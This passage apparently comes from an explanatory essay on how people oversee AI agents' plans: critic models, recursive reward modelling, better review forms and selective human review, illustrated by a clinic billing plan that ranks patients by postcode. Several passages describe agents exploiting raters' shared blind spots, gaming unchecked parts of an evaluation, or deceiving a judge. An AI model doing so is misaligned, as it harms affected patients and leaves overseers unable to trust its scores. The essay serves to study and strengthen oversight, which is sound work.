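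Showing people arguments for both sides made no detectable difference in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The results were slightly better in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), where 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which got 75% of the questions right. Half of the people read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They did better than the other half on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall.

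In a second study, Recchia and colleagues asked people to check GPT-4's answers by searching online. Some also got guidance from GPT-4 on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Once people have seen an answer, they may look mainly for evidence that supports it, so telling the manager to "do some research" on a plan she already likes could make her more confident in it even if it is a bad plan.

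Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. They think this was partly because people relied on their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. The clinic's manager may keep her advantage for longer, because she knows things that models haven't learned from public text, such as which of her patients has just been bereaved.

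Raters who all read the same AI critique may also make more similar errors. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, and the closer agreement may only reflect the shared critique. When raters have different blind spots, their errors partly cancel out in training, but if they all miss the flaws that the critic missed, an agent can learn to exploit that shared blind spot.

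One precaution is to have people rate a plan before they see any AI opinion. The experts in *EduPanel* (2026) did this when they scored teaching videos. They then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had secretly changed by at least two points, and could revise their own. A developer could test plan reviews in a similar way, by planting an unfair step in a plan to see whether the AI critic finds it, and a false criticism in the critic's review to see whether the rater rejects it.

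It also helps to check each criticism separately, because two reviewers can give a plan the same score when one has found a serious problem, such as a ranking based on postcodes, and the other has only objected to the punctuation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged whether each criticism of a paper was correct, important and supported by evidence.

### Recursive reward modelling

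Some plans are too complicated for the manager to judge even with a list of criticisms. Suppose an agent proposes a billing system for fifty clinics, with different letters for thousands of patients. Leike and colleagues suggested training a series of agents for this kind of problem, an approach they call recursive reward modelling. At the clinic it could work like this:

1. People rate an assistant on an easy task, such as finding pairs of patients who owe the same amount but get different letters.
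2. With this assistant's help, the manager rates one clinic's plans, and a developer uses her ratings to train an agent.
3. That agent helps her judge the plan for fifty clinics, by checking each clinic's part and summarising what it finds.

At each stage, the assistant's task has to be simpler than that of the agent it helps to judge. In Leike and colleagues' example, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels gets help from assistants that summarise the plot or check the grammar, because reading every draft would take too long.

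They warn that the smaller tasks must cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks which patients get which letter, the next agent can assign the letters in whatever way raises its score on the parts that are checked. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out.

They left open whether mistakes would build up from one stage to the next. Suppose each of three stages loses a tenth of the faults that reach it, and nobody recovers them. Then about 73% of the faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the manager. Independent checks could raise that share, but a shared bias could lower it much further. For example, if the manager taught the first assistant that sorting by postcode is normal, that assistant won't report the practice, and later agents trained with its help will have no reason to question it.

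There is little evidence for the full method. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they don't know whether critics can support the later steps. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments with people and AI systems in which judging a criticism was easier than criticising the original answer, and judging that judgement was easier again, which supports one assumption behind the method. But the experiments didn't involve training a chain of agents to judge plans. Someone who only checks criticisms also can't notice a fault that none of them mentions.

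Researchers also have trouble comparing this approach with its rivals. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposed measuring how much each method rewards an AI for telling the truth rather than deceiving its judge, but demonstrated the measure only on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) still described it as premature to rank recursive reward modelling, debate and step-by-step scoring for agents in real use.

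### A better review form

The manager's present form has one question, "How good is this plan, from 1 to 5?", and an optional box for comments. She can complete it without thinking about fairness at all. A better form would make the use of postcodes hard to miss:

| Question | Who answers | Answer for the postcode plan |
|---|---|---|
| What information decides how each patient is treated? | The agent | Their postcode |
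| What happens to two patients who each owe £400 and had always paid on time before, one on Mill Lane and one on Park Avenue? | A software test | Park Avenue gets a friendly reminder and instalments. Mill Lane gets a final notice and seven days to pay. |
| Who else could the plan affect? | The agent, then the manager | Patients' children and partners |
| Which steps can nobody undo? | The agent, then the manager | Sending the letters and passing accounts to debt collectors |
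| How well will it recover the money, from 1 to 5, and why? | The manager | "4. Most late payers have just lost the invoice." |
| How fairly does it treat people, from 1 to 5, and why? | The manager | "1. Mill Lane gets a worse letter for the same debt." |

The two invented patients are the most important part. The clinic can add these patients, identical except for their addresses, to a copy of its records and run the first three steps without sending anything. The result doesn't depend on how the agent describes its ranking, so the test would still work if the agent called patients on poorer streets "slow to engage". Farquhar and colleagues similarly exposed the hidden bias in loan decisions by swapping applicants' nationalities. But the test can only detect bias in the details somebody thinks to vary, so changing the addresses wouldn't reveal whether the agent sorted patients by first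 name.

Separate scores for effectiveness and ethics keep a good forecast from hiding an unfair step, as long as the manager thinks about each separately. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbots' answers reduced a complicated evaluation form to simpler impressions. They also took dense writing and many references as signs of quality, even when the references weren't credible. A manager who likes a plan could likewise give it two high scores for the same reason.

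When people have to give a reason for their score, the agent can learn what to change and the developer can see what the score was for. But reasons and scores don't always match. In the small peer-review test, an AI read four reviewers' comments and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8, but the reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Either the AI misread the comments or the comments left out what had mattered most to the reviewers.

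DxHF, an interface that Shi describes, breaks two answers into separate claims and links the ones that correspond. The form could do the same for a choice between two plans, so that the manager would see "rank by postcode" opposite "send everyone the same reminder" instead of having to find the difference in two pages of text.

No published study seems to have tested whether separate scores, required reasons, or lists of affected people and irreversible steps help people notice that a plan is unethical. *ReplayRCA* (2026) pauses an agent before every irreversible action, but the supervisor that decides whether to step in is another AI.

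The closest test with people found only limited benefits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An agent's explanation can therefore make people more confident that they have checked its work properly without improving their judgement of it.

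People can also do many checks and still miss the one that matters. The 36 people who oversaw coding agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. This is a good reason for the form to include the result for Mill Lane and Park Avenue, instead of a box marked "I have checked that this plan is fair".

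A longer form also brings back the risk of habitual approval. If the manager has to answer her four questions even for a plan to reorder printer paper, she'll soon start copying her previous answers.

### Experts and selective review

Expert raters can supply knowledge that a rating form can't. A debt adviser would know how people react to a final notice, and a lawyer would know whether the clinic can share treatment records with a collection agency. But experts can still forecast badly, as they did with AI research ideas. The clinic should therefore ask the debt adviser what could go wrong for patients before asking how much money will come in.

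AI reviewers can't simply replace human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of committee members after a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Of those surveyed, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions about reviews of research papers, not counts of confirmed mistakes, but they suggest that people and AI reviewers miss different things.

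Cost is the main limit. Goel and colleagues' comparison took 225 hours of expert time for 100 research problems, so they did it only once, at the end. If the clinic paid three debt advisers £40 an hour to spend 45 minutes each on a plan, the review would cost £90, which is reasonable for a plan affecting several hundred patients. The same review of 10,000 training plans would cost a developer £900,000.

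Selective review lets people spend their time on the cases that seem to need it. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about AI judges, people read only the agent runs in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error, because looking for errors in the other runs would have taken much more work. The weakness of this method is that people never see bad runs in which the judge flagged no errors.

Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. When people took over the 280 (about 15%) on which it was least confident and decided by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they also saw the search results and quotations.

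Their figures also imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences it judged without human raters. These make up about three quarters of the mistakes left in the best version, and more careful work by the human raters could not have corrected them.

This could be a bigger problem with plans. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its facts were right, but a model could be completely confident that ranking patients by how likely they are to pay is normal business practice. People might then never see the plans that most need their judgement.

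Checking some unflagged plans at random can show whether an AI that flags unfair plans is missing some. Suppose a billing company produces 1,000 plans a month, of which 50 are unfair. Its AI flags 100 plans, including 40 of the unfair ones, so the other 900 contain 10 unfair plans. If people check 50 of those 900 at random, they have about a 44% chance of finding at least one unfair plan that month. Over six months, the chance is about 97%. The company would probably discover the problem, but many unfair plans would already have gone ahead.

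The clinic can also choose which plans to review based on what they do, regardless of how confident the AI is. It could automatically send a plan to a person if the plan treats patients differently because of personal information or passes their accounts to somebody else, both of which the postcode plan does.
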